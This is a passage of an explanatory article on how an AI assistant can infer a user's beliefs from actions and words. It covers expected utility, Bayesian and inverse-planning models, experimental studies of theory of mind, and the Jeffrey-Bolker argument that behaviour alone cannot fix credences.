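# How an AI assistant can infer what its user believes, and how it can identify the user at all

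## What it means to attribute beliefs to a user

An AI assistant, also called a robot or a helper agent in the research literature, is a computer system that acts for a person, its user. To plan a trip for the user or answer their question, the assistant often needs some idea of what they believe, which it can infer only from their actions and words. *Belief ascription* is any procedure that assigns beliefs to a person or program based on their actions or words. Its vocabulary comes mostly from decision theory, the study of how beliefs and wants combine to produce choices. Some of the oldest objections to belief ascription come from philosophers who doubted, in the 1950s, that anyone could define a belief by behaviour alone.

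### Credence, utility and an umbrella

People hold some beliefs more strongly than others. For example, a person can be certain that she is alive but only fairly confident that she will stay dry this afternoon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls this strength *credence* and represents it as a number, so someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. *Utility* is a number for how much a person wants an outcome. Contemporary decision theorists mostly treat it as a measure of preference, not of pleasure or money.

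The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* puts the two together in a small case. A walker (call her Ruth) must choose between taking an umbrella and leaving it at home. Her credence in rain is 0.6, and her utilities are these:

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 |

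The *expected utility* of an act A is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes o, each multiplied by the probability that A leads to it: EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o). Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 whatever the weather, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Expected utility theory recommends the act with the higher total, so Ruth should take the umbrella. With these utilities, she should leave it only if her credence in rain is no higher than 0.5, the point at which the two acts tie.

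The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose Ruth's credence in rain is still 0.6, but taking the umbrella has a utility of 4, getting wet 2 and walking free 8. She ranks the outcomes as before, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. She should leave it at home unless her credence in rain exceeds two thirds.

*Bayesian updating* is the standard rule for changing credences in response to evidence. Suppose that before Ruth opens the curtains, she divides her credence among four possibilities: 0.54 for clouds and rain, 0.06 for a clear sky and rain later, 0.16 for clouds and no rain, and 0.24 for a clear sky and no rain. She looks out and the sky is clear. Under the rule, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she sets her credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero and multiplies the others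 by a common factor so that they sum to 1. The remaining credences, 0.06 and 0.24, become 0.2 and 0.8. Her credence in rain has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2, and with the original utilities, leaving the umbrella now scores 8 and taking it scores 5. If she had seen clouds, her credence in rain would have risen to about 0.77, and she should have taken the umbrella.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action for every situation it may face. "Take the umbrella if it is cloudy, leave it if it is clear" is a policy. Ruth can calculate its score before she opens the curtains as 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.9, which is more than the 5 she gets from always taking the umbrella.

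Real people are less consistent than this. Their credences in a claim and its denial may not even sum to 1. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial. If she will pay for a bet in proportion to her credence, she will pay $75 for a ticket that returns $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket that returns $100 if it is false, so she spends $105 for a guaranteed $100. No probability function describes her actual credences. An assistant that ascribes one to her has already adjusted them, and has made its own choices about how.

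### Four things that are easy to confuse

Ruth also has an assistant on her phone. Its "beliefs" here are the probabilities its program uses in its computations, and nothing below depends on whether it has beliefs in a richer sense. One afternoon, the situation is as follows.

- The truth: no rain will fall.
- The user's credence, P_H: Ruth has looked at the clear sky, and her credence in rain is 0.2.
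- The assistant's own credence, P_A: it has read a forecast and puts rain at 0.9.
- The *estimated user credence*, which is the assistant's estimate of P_H: 0.8. The assistant registered that Ruth opened the weather app at breakfast, and it assumes that she read the forecast. She had in fact opened the app for the pollen count.

Even a good forecast of 0.9 fails one day in ten, so the assistant has not necessarily made a mistake about the weather. Errors arise when the assistant uses one of these quantities in place of another.

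| The mix-up | What the assistant does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| P_A for the truth | Announces rain as a fact and ignores a later radar picture of the clouds turning away | Ruth carries the umbrella for nothing, when better evidence was at hand |
| P_H for the truth | Drops the forecast because Ruth seems confident | She stays dry today by luck; if the forecasts are reliable, she gets wet on nine such days in ten |
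| P_A for P_H | Assumes that Ruth expects rain as strongly as it does, and watches her leave without the umbrella | It concludes that she hardly minds getting wet |
| The estimate for P_H | Keeps quiet about the forecast, on the assumption that she knows it already | She decides without the one fact that would have changed her decision |
| The estimate for P_A | Hears Ruth say that it looks dry, lowers its estimate of her credence to 0.3, and lowers its own credence in rain to match | It books her an outdoor table, having thrown away the forecast |
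| The estimate for the truth | Grades its guess about Ruth by whether rain fell | On a wet day its guess of 0.8 scores well, though Ruth's credence was 0.2; in time the guess becomes a second weather forecast |

Using P_A in place of P_H does the most lasting damage, because it also makes the assistant wrong about what the user wants. If Ruth had a credence of 0.9 in rain and still left the umbrella behind, getting wet would have to be worth more than about 4.4 to her, nearly as much as staying dry under an umbrella, but its true value to her is 0. An assistant that stores 4.4 as that value will stop warning her about rain on later days too, when she would have been glad of the warning.

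A statement about what someone believes doesn't imply that the belief is true or that it is false. In *Perceiving*, the philosopher Chisholm (1957) notes that "James believes there are tigers in India" implies neither that there are tigers in India nor that there are none, and the same holds for its denial. "James shot a tiger", by contrast, implies that there was a tiger. Chisholm also points out that a true statement about what someone knows may become false when one description is replaced with another of the same person or thing. In 1944 most people knew that Eisenhower was in command, and Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but it doesn't follow that people knew then that the man who would succeed Truman was in command. An assistant that is well informed can make this mistake about its user. Ruth may know that her grey jacket hangs by the door but have forgotten that it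 is her only waterproof. The assistant, with the receipt on file, must not conclude that she knows a waterproof hangs by the door.

### Actions and words as evidence

If Ruth leaves her umbrella on its hook, that is evidence about her credence only if the assistant also assumes something about what she wants. With the first set of utilities above, leaving it shows that her credence is below 0.5, but with the second set it shows only that her credence is below two thirds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on behaviorism also uses an umbrella to illustrate the general point, which it traces to Chisholm and Peter Geach. The belief that it might rain disposes a person to carry an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry, and vice versa. Pretending further weakens the link between behavior and mental states, since someone with a strong enough wish to seem in pain, or free of it, can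 behave accordingly.

This point did much to discredit logical behaviorism, which defined each mental state by the behaviour it disposes a person to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attributing a belief to someone on a behaviorist view describes what the person might do, not an internal state. The *Internet Encyclopedia* describes a fallback, which is to ascribe beliefs and wants all together instead of one at a time. Inverse planning takes a similar approach, inferring beliefs and goals by asking which ones would make the observed actions sensible.

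Chisholm tried using surprise, instead of action, to identify what a person expects regardless of what she wants, and found that this fails too. In his example, Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railroad station. If he meets her there but takes her for a stranger, he won't react as if his expectation has come true. If he meets her there but thinks he is at the bus terminal, he may be startled. Each attempt to fix the test requires assuming something else that Jones believes or wants.

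The effort an action takes can also obscure what a person wants. Zhang, Wu and Jokinen, in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Theory of Mind Across Time*, describe Janice, who picks tea on a day when the coffee is on a high shelf. The next day the tea is higher and the coffee higher still, and she climbs on a stool for the tea. On the third day both are within easy reach and she takes coffee. She had chosen tea earlier because she was reluctant to climb for the coffee. In their experiment, ten people watched simulated robots, each with a hidden preference, walk to one of two charging stations, and rated which station each robot preferred. In five of the eight tasks, the early pictures suggested one station and later pictures the other. A model that applied Bayesian updating to the same pictures tracked the human ratings fairly well (R² = 0.78) and was more cautious than the people. Ten people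 is a small sample, and the task concerned preferences, not beliefs, but inferring beliefs is difficult for the same reason. Several states of mind can explain one act, and an observer can only separate them by seeing the person act in different circumstances. Neither the people nor the model had to act on their conclusions, whereas an assistant that moved Janice's jars after the first day might put the wrong one within reach.

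Asking the user what they believe avoids some of these problems but creates others. In *Towards formalizing universality*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano treats answers to questions as a straightforward way to ascribe beliefs, but notes that this fails when someone answers dishonestly or when a Spanish speaker is questioned in English. Even sincere answers can be vague. "It might rain" fits a credence of 0.2 or 0.6, which call for different decisions about taking an umbrella. People can also misreport their own confidence, as when someone says she is sure it will stay dry and then packs a raincoat.

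Even a clear and honest sentence needs interpreting. Chisholm's example is Karl, a German speaker who sees a fox, mistakes it for a dog and says "Hund". A listener unaware of the mistake could conclude that "Hund" applies to foxes. The listener must know what Karl believes the animal is to interpret the word correctly, but relies on Karl's words to learn what he believes.

A person's bets can suggest a precise number for her credence without relying on her self-description, but they also depend on what she wants. If Ruth will pay up to $60 for a ticket that returns $100 if it rains, that suggests her credence in rain is 0.6. But as the *Bayesian Epistemology* entry points out, someone who hates the anxiety of gambling will refuse the ticket even at a low price, however confident she is.

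### Why an assistant needs the user's beliefs

An assistant that ignored its user's beliefs would misread instructions. Suppose Ruth asks a household robot to fetch her umbrella from the car, but the umbrella is in the hall cupboard. If the robot takes her request literally, it will search the car and come back with nothing. By attributing to her the false belief that the umbrella is in the car, the robot can infer that she wants the umbrella wherever it is, and get it from the cupboard.

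Feedback is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the assistant has persuaded Ruth to take the umbrella and she grumbles about it. She may hate carrying umbrellas, in which case the assistant should revise its estimate of her utilities. Or she may have thought all along that the day would be dry, in which case it should leave that estimate alone and explain the forecast better next time. The complaint sounds the same either way, so a system that learns from complaints without modelling the beliefs behind them will sometimes learn the wrong lesson.

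An assistant also needs to judge which false beliefs are worth correcting, because reporting every difference between P_H and P_A would annoy the user. If Ruth's credence is 0.6 and the assistant's is 0.9, she will take the umbrella anyway, so there is little point in speaking up. If hers is 0.2, she will leave it, and by the assistant's credences that choice has an expected utility of 1, compared with 5 for taking it. A warning is worth giving in the second case because the credence at which her decision changes lies between hers and the assistant's. To know that, the assistant needs to estimate her credence and her utilities, and how far off each estimate might be.

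The assistant might also need P_H to decide what to do itself, though this use is more contentious. For example, putting a folding umbrella in Ruth's bag could be a sensible precaution according to P_A but add useless weight according to P_H. Under *value learning*, the assistant learns her utilities and maximises them in expectation using its own credences. Under *policy alignment*, which Abram Demski proposes in *Policy Alignment*, it chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to her credences and utilities. Christiano remarks that serving users can include deferring to their beliefs when users disagree with the engineers who built the product.

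### Where the views part

Researchers disagree about whether any amount of evidence can settle what a user believes. Christiano does not want to claim that there is a unique answer to what a human "really" believes, since different reasonable procedures would attribute different beliefs to the same person. He gives the example of a chess program, whose moves imply beliefs about chess if we assume it plays to win, but beliefs about people if we assume it plays to look human. Demski raises the more specific problem that even a perfectly rational user's probabilities and utilities can change together without changing any of the user's choices. He reports that Stuart Armstrong, who has shown how hard it is to infer human values, is still optimistic because we already know so much about people.

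Stated probabilities seem to avoid the problem, since a user who says "I'd say 20%" reports the credence directly. How much the number helps depends on what the assistant may assume about the user's honesty and self-knowledge, and on whether a statement is anything more than another piece of behaviour to explain.

Whose beliefs should guide the assistant's action is a separate dispute, which even exact knowledge of the user's credences, P_H, would not settle. When P_H and the assistant's own credences, P_A, differ over the consequences of a plan, the assistant cannot fully follow both.

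So far Ruth has been the only person in the story, but an assistant may have to tell several people apart. A speaker in a kitchen picks up the voices of a whole family and their guests, and several people may use one account on a shared computer. The problem is more basic for an assistant that works from a formal decision procedure, because its designer must specify, in terms the program can use, which of the many things in the world is the user.

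Demski grants that a policy-aligned assistant needs its own beliefs to estimate the user's probabilities and utilities. Its estimate of the user's credence therefore depends partly on P_A. Ruth's assistant estimated her credence at 0.8 because of something it believed about people who open weather apps, and improving its weather forecasts would not have corrected that estimate.

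## Inferring beliefs from what a person does

Ruth's assistant overestimated how confident she was that it would rain because it assumed that people who open a weather app read the forecast. Any inference from an action to a belief needs some assumption of this kind. Inverse planning, the search for beliefs and wants that would make an action sensible, makes such assumptions precise enough to calculate with. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed it as a model of how people understand each other's actions, and roboticists have since used it in machines that help people.

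A single action is weak evidence about a belief, but a user acts all day in changing circumstances, so the evidence accumulates. Her actions take effort, so a detour is evidence that she expected something from it. An observer who knows what she could see also knows something about what she had reason to believe. A model that allows for mistakes can use them as evidence too, because a person who keeps turning the wrong way is probably mistaken about where things are. Together, these points make a fairly strong case for inferring beliefs from actions, and most of them have some experimental support.

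### Four explanations for one umbrella

Suppose an assistant has a new user, Sam, and watches him leave home without his umbrella. Carrying the umbrella lowers Sam's utility by 1. Getting wet lowers it by 10 if he minds rain and by 1 if he hardly minds it. His credence in rain is either 0.05 or 0.5. The assistant doesn't know how much Sam minds rain or which credence he has, so it has four hypotheses about him.

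It begins with a *prior*, the probability it gives each hypothesis before it sees what Sam does. With no reason to favor any hypothesis, it gives each one 0.25.

Next it needs a rule that connects beliefs and wants to actions. If the rule had Sam always choose the better option, one slip on his part would eliminate the true hypothesis for good. The usual rule makes better options more likely without making them certain:

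P(a) ∝ exp(β × EU(a))

The probability that a person takes an action is proportional to the exponential of β times the action's expected utility. Researchers call this the *noisy-rational* or *softmax* rule. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best.

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of −1 whatever the weather. If Sam minds rain and has a credence of 0.05 that it will rain, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.05 × −10 = −0.5. With β = 1, he leaves it with probability exp(−0.5) / (exp(−0.5) + exp(−1)), or about 0.62.

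Finally, the assistant multiplies each prior by the probability of what Sam did under that hypothesis, and rescales the products to sum to 1. The rescaled values are the *posterior* probabilities. Together they form a *joint* posterior, because each hypothesis covers both what Sam believes and what Sam wants.

| Hypothesis about Sam | Expected utility of leaving the umbrella | Probability that he leaves it | Posterior |
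|---|---|---|---|
| Minds rain, credence 0.05 | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Hardly minds, credence 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Minds rain, credence 0.5 | −5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Hardly minds, credence 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The assistant can now nearly rule out that Sam both minds rain and gives it even odds, and the probability that his credence is 0.05 has risen from 0.5 to 0.68. But a Sam who minds rain and doesn't expect it is exactly as likely as a Sam who gives it even odds and hardly minds it. This is because his credence affects this choice only when multiplied by the cost of getting wet, and 0.05 × 10 equals 0.5 × 1. Watching him make the same choice a hundred times would not distinguish the two possibilities, and neither would a different β.

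Observing a different action can help separate what Sam believes from what he wants. Suppose that on another day a lawn sprinkler blocks his path, and taking a dry detour lowers his utility by 4. He is certain to get wet if he goes straight on, so his credence in rain doesn't matter. If he minds getting wet, he takes the detour with a probability above 0.99; if he hardly minds, the probability is about 0.05. If he takes it, the probability that he minds rain and had a credence of 0.05 on the morning of the umbrella rises to 0.88, and the total probability that his credence was 0.05 rises to 0.93. The detour is evidence about what Sam wants, which lets the assistant treat his earlier choice about the umbrella as evidence about what he believed. This assumes that his dislike of water stays the same from day to day, which is more plausible than assuming that his forecast does.

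If Sam walks straight through the spray, the assistant learns that he hardly minds getting wet, but it still can't tell how likely he thinks rain is. It gives a probability of 0.54 to the low value of his credence and 0.46 to the high one. To find out more, it needs to see him make a choice in which rain matters more. Suppose that on the morning he decides about the umbrella, a friend hands him a paper portfolio before he leaves, which makes a soaking worse for him by a further 10. If he still leaves the umbrella behind, the probability that his credence is 0.05 rises to about 0.98. The assistant could also distinguish the two values by asking Sam for a number, provided it can trust his answer.

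### The student who walked past his lunch

Two well-known studies tested whether people reason about each other in roughly this way. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) showed participants animations of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican truck sometimes come. In one animation, the student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, turns back and eats Korean food.

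Observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck was behind the building, though no Mexican truck appears in the scene. The reasoning resembles Sam's case. Suppose that looking behind the building adds ten steps, each with a penalty of 1. The walk is worthwhile only if the student's credence that a better truck is there, multiplied by how much better it is, exceeds 10. A credence of 0.5 with a gain of 20 would put him right at that threshold, as would a credence of 0.25 with a gain of 40. Turning back then shows that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese, which leaves Mexican as what he was hoping for. But his actions don't show how confident he was that the truck was there or how much he wanted Mexican food. Baker and colleagues call the inference "fundamentally ill-posed" for this reason, and the model spreads its probability over the combinations of belief and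 desire.

The model also includes the student's eyesight, which the umbrella example left out. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write the calculation for a single action as

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

S is the situation, P is what the student perceives, D is his desires, and A is his action. B₀ is his beliefs before he looks, and B₁ is his beliefs after. From right to left, the factors are the prior, what he can see from where he stands, how a Bayesian would update on seeing it, and how someone with those beliefs and desires would act under the softmax rule. The observer can therefore infer the student's beliefs from what the student sees as well as from what he does. If Sam's assistant had known that he looked out at a black sky, it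 would have favoured a credence of 0.5 before seeing whether he took the umbrella.

Sixteen people rated, on a seven-point scale, how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought was in the hidden spot before he set off. In 2011, over the 54 animations that ran to the end, the model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at r = 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. The 2017 paper gives figures for 73 animations and compares the full model with simpler ones:

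| Model | What it assumes | Desires (r) | Beliefs (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | The student plans, pays for each step and sees only what is in view | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| True belief | He knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| No cost | Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion heuristic | No mental states, only weights for movement towards each spot | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The "no cost" result supports the claim about effort. If walking takes no effort, a detour is hardly evidence of anything, and the model loses almost all of its ability to infer beliefs but keeps much of its ability to infer desires.

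The motion heuristic is harder to dismiss, because it predicts people's belief ratings as well as the full model does, using only five weights fitted to those ratings. Baker and colleagues reply that its predictions bunch into two clusters and that it does worst of all the models on desires. Their second experiment is a better reply. Participants could no longer see the trucks (now carts) and had to infer where each one was from the path of an agent who could see them and whose preferences the participants knew. The full model correlated with their answers at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for a heuristic with 48 fitted weights. An assistant could use the same inference to learn about the world from the actions of a user who has seen more of it.

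Desires were easier to infer than beliefs in both papers. In the earlier paper, Baker and colleagues suggest that this is because actions point to their goals. Reaching for a glass shows a person's goal more directly than any movement shows what they think is in it. Small changes in the campus layout also shifted people's belief ratings but hardly affected their desire ratings.

The 2011 and 2017 experiments both had 16 participants, 78 animations and five paths with no rational explanation, so their correlations are probably not independent results. More importantly, the student is a shape on a screen and has no beliefs, so the correlations measure the model's agreement with spectators rather than its accuracy about what someone believes. The 2017 analysis also excludes the five irrational paths, which produced most of the largest errors in the 2011 analysis, whereas a real user's record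 will include irrational behavior.

### Ignorance and temptation

The softmax rule treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes follow a pattern. If someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, a model that assumes his mistakes are random will infer that he likes smoking more than any of his other options. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) account for two such patterns by modeling agents who can have false beliefs and can be inconsistent over time.

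The inconsistency comes from *hyperbolic discounting*, under which a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures the person's impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30 he changes his mind and takes the $100. A *sophisticated* agent foresees this change, unlike a *naive* one.

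In the paper's example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in, as a naive planner who prefers the café would. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. If Beth's route also passes a noodle shop that is closed today, she might have been avoiding temptation, or she might have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The model allows for both explanations. It infers the agent's credences, utilities, type, impatience and noise level together from the path, using the same prior-times-likelihood calculation as for Sam.

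Evans and colleagues then compared the model with people. When 120 participants knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had seen her choose the café twice before, they gave their highest ratings to explanations about temptation. Another 71 people, who lacked that background, wrote their own explanations and favoured false beliefs and plain preferences over temptation. The model and the participants agreed on the top three explanations for each path. The same path can therefore be evidence of a false belief or almost no evidence of one, depending on what the observer already knows about the person. Each further weakness that an assistant thinks its user might have also gives it another way to explain her actions without a false belief.

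In a final experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once. A model that ignored temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. The full model assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, and 54% of participants also judged that the agent preferred the café. With a margin of 7 points, the participants' result is compatible with an even split, so it only weakly supports the full model. It is evidence against the idea that people simply assume someone likes best whatever she chooses most often.

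### Flying the spacecraft you think you have

A user can also be wrong about how things work. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied mistaken beliefs about *dynamics*, the rules by which actions change the world. They observed that an action that seems clumsy can be a good one for the machine the user thinks she is operating. For example, a driver who underestimates how far her car will slide on ice brakes too late, but she would stop in time if the road were as she believed.

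Earlier methods mostly assumed that the user knows the dynamics, and inferred her goal. Reddy and colleagues reversed this. They gave people tasks with known goals and searched for the dynamics under which their actions would have been most likely. In their version of the softmax rule, a user in state s picks action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

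R is the reward for the step, V is the value of carrying on from the next state s′, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The expectation is over the next states that the user *believes* will follow, according to dynamics T. This method sets R to the known reward and fits T, whereas standard methods set T to the real dynamics and fit R.

Knowing the user's goal isn't enough to infer her beliefs if she only ever has one goal. The algorithm could explain anything she did on that task by assuming she believes every button leads straight to the target. Training on several tasks with different targets rules out this explanation, because a single set of beliefs about the buttons has to account for her behaviour on all of them. In one simulation, an artificial user steered a sliding object as though inertia didn't exist, and kept overshooting. The algorithm recovered this mistaken belief from the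 user's attempts to reach 49 targets.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. They played as though gravity were weaker than it is, and often crashed. The algorithm compared 100 random settings of the game's physics and found that a slower game best explained the players' actions. An assistant could work out where each command would have taken the craft in the slower game, and send the real command that came closest to that result. Each person flew 45 rounds with this help and 45 without. With help, they landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

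This is good evidence that the inferred physics was useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed it. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help anyone with slow reactions, even someone who understood the physics correctly. Reddy and colleagues note that a person may know the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to compute. The model that assisted each player also came from earlier players' flights. A later check on each player's own flights produced the same model, so the study found a mistake that the group shared and didn't test whether the method could tell one player's beliefs from another's.

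### A planted false belief

The food-truck and restaurant studies have no real belief to check the inferred one against. *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2021) solved this by planting a false belief in the participants. Teams of three had 15 minutes to search a collapsed office building in the video game Minecraft for injured victims, and they could leave numbered blocks by the doors as messages. In two players' legends, marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "regular victims here". The third player's legend had the two meanings swapped, and nobody told the team that the legends might differ.

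The researchers' program, ToMCAT, had to work out which player held the swapped legend. It tracked which victims appeared on each player's screen and which markers the player put down afterward. A player who has just seen a victim and places marker 1 is probably using the swapped legend. The program also accounted for the fact that the team might have agreed on one meaning, which would lead some players to place markers against their own legend. It learned from data how often players with each combination of beliefs place each marker, rather than deriving their choices from utilities.

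In cross-validation on 52 missions, ToMCAT found the right player 65% of the time (give or take 17 points), against 33% for guessing. On 12 further missions, it scored 41% and human observers scored 33%, or about five right answers against four. The observers' result matters more than the program's, because they did no better than chance at spotting a real false belief in real people. This is a reason for caution about experiments that treat human spectators' judgement as the standard. However, a busy rescue is harder to follow than a walk to lunch, and twelve missions are too few to settle the point.

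ToMCAT failed mostly when players hardly used the markers or used them for something else. One player put down marker 2 to flag rooms full of rubble. The program detected no victims nearby and treated this as evidence of the swapped legend. It also assumed that players notice every victim on their screens, and it didn't use the voice chat, where teammates might well have cleared up the confusion.

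An observer can sometimes infer a person's beliefs from what she has seen, without considering her choices. *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of cameras that tracks cups as people move them between rooms. The system assumes that a person keeps believing what she last saw until she gets information to the contrary. If she puts a red cup in one room and someone else carries it off while she is away, the system infers that she thinks the cup is still there. The method needs no assumption about what she wants, so it avoids the problem of telling Sam's fear of rain from his expectation of it. But it covers only beliefs that come from seeing, so it would miss the change in her belief if someone phoned to tell her where the cup went.

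### Explanations that are not on the list

Each of these systems chose from a list that its designers wrote. The food-truck model had three options for what was in the hidden parking spot. ToMCAT had two possible legends and the information that exactly one player had the odd one. When the truth isn't on the list, Bayes' rule still produces probabilities that sum to 1, favoring the wrong answers that fit best. This happened with the rubble. A user's real reasons for an action are seldom on a list written beforehand, so good results in these small worlds don't show how accurate an assistant would be in someone's home.

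The problem is much harder when both the goal and the beliefs are unknown. Reddy and colleagues tried learning rewards and believed dynamics together. Their method beat random behaviour but did much worse than learning the beliefs first on tasks with known goals. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) also estimate both at once in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They note that without some restriction, an algorithm cannot tell a truly high reward from a falsely optimistic belief about what an action will lead to. They therefore use a prior that the person understands the world accurately, with an adjustable weight, λ, and claim only that this eases the problem to some extent. A high λ is reasonable for an expert demonstrating a skill, but for an ordinary user it comes close to replacing P_H with P_A, the mistake that would lead Ruth's assistant to conclude that she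 hardly minds getting wet.

A longer list also takes more computation to search, since the program has to work out what the person would have done under every hypothesis. How much more depends heavily on the method. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to infer an agent's goal from a single snapshot. An earlier method needed over 300,000 simulated paths per goal on a seven-by-seven grid. The new method got comparable results from ten, by simulating only paths that pass through the agent's square. Goals are easier to infer than beliefs, but this reduction suggests that computing power may not be the main obstacle.

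Some newer systems already combine language models with inverse planning. LaBToM, for example, uses a language model to turn sentences about belief into formulas that a planning model can evaluate. A language model could also add explanations to the list that no designer thought of, such as a player who marks rubble. But a longer list doesn't always bring the assistant closer to an answer. Suppose a language model suggests that Sam may have a hood, which would cut the penalty for getting wet from 10 to 1. A Sam who minds rain, gives it even odds and has a hood is just as likely to leave the umbrella as the two Sams who were already tied. If the assistant splits its prior for "minds rain, credence 0.5" equally between a Sam with a hood and one without, the probability that he expected a dry day falls from 0.68 to 0.59.

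## Why behaviour alone does not fix a person's beliefs

After the morning of the umbrella, Sam's assistant couldn't tell whether he thought rain was unlikely or only mildly disliked getting wet. Watching him detour round the sprinkler helped to separate the two. The strongest argument against inferring beliefs from behaviour is that some combinations of beliefs and wants lead to the same choice in every situation a person could face, so watching more choices would not separate them. This is true even of perfectly rational people, and allowing for mistakes gives an observer far more combinations to consider.

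### Trading credence for utility

The argument about rational people goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In Jeffrey's version of decision theory, a person has credences and utilities for *worlds*, which are complete ways things could turn out, including what she herself does. The value of a statement A is the average utility of the worlds in which A is true, weighted by her credence in each:

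V(A) = Σ P(w)U(w) / P(A)

The sum runs over the worlds w in which A is true. She takes her umbrella if "I take my umbrella" has a higher value than "I leave it".

The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so suppose that her average utility over all worlds is 0. Now pick a number c and replace her credences and utilities with new ones:

P'(w) = P(w)(cU(w) + 1)

U'(w) = U(w) / (cU(w) + 1)

The new credences are positive as long as c is close enough to 0 that cU(w) + 1 is positive in every world. They still sum to 1, because the change adds c × Σ P(w)U(w) to the total, and that sum is the average utility, 0. In each world the factor cU(w) + 1 cancels when the new credence multiplies the new utility, so P'(w)U'(w) = P(w)U(w). Summing the new credences over the worlds in which A is true gives P'(A) = P(A)(cV(A) + 1). The new value of A is therefore

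V'(A) = P(A)V(A) / P'(A) = V(A) / (cV(A) + 1)

The new value depends only on the old value and always rises with it, so if the person preferred any A to any B before the change, they still do afterwards. Demski named this change the *Jeffrey-Bolker rotation* in *Policy Alignment*.

For example, a user called Nadia gives each of four worlds a credence of 0.25. The last two columns show her credences and utilities after a rotation with c = 0.1.

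| World | P | U | P' | U' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, rain | 0.25 | 2 | 0.30 | 1.67 |
| Umbrella, dry | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| No umbrella, rain | 0.25 | −6 | 0.10 | −15 |
| No umbrella, dry | 0.25 | 4 | 0.35 | 2.86 |

Before the rotation, taking the umbrella has a value of 1 and leaving it has a value of −1. Afterwards the values are 0.91 and −1.11, so she takes it either way. She also still prefers a dry day to a wet one, and all her other rankings are unchanged. But her credence in rain has fallen from 0.50 to 0.40, and the utility of a soaking has fallen from −6 to −15. Her preferences fit both sets of numbers, so we can't tell from them how likely she thinks rain is.

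In this example the new credence in rain is 0.5 − c. All four credences are positive only if c lies between −1/4 and 1/6, so Nadia's credence in rain could be anything between 1/3 and 3/4. An observer who knew every choice she would make, in real and imaginary situations, couldn't narrow that range.

Demski gives a more extreme case, of an agent that wants to maximise love and seems to ignore evidence that love isn't real. Its actions fit two different descriptions. The agent may give the possibility that love isn't real a very low prior probability, or it may not care what happens in that case and so leave that possibility out of its plans.

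The rotation changes some of Nadia's credences more than others. Since P'(A) = P(A)(cV(A) + 1), her credence in A stays the same if V(A) is 0, the average. If she has no stake in a coin toss, heads has average value to her, and every rotation leaves her credence in heads unchanged. Only her credences in things she hopes for or fears are ambiguous. This ambiguity shrinks as her utilities become more extreme, because c must then be closer to 0 to keep every credence from turning negative. If her utilities had neither an upper nor a lower limit, c would have to be 0, and only one set of credences would fit her behaviour. But no finite record of behaviour could show that someone's utilities are unlimited, and it seems doubtful that anyone's are.

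### Why Savage gets a unique answer

In the framework the statistician Leonard Savage published in the 1950s, a rational person's preferences do fix a single credence for each state of the world, such as rain or no rain. Savage describes an act by the outcome it leads to in each state, and he assumes that an outcome has the same utility whichever state it occurs in. Without that assumption, the same preferences would be compatible with more than one set of credences.

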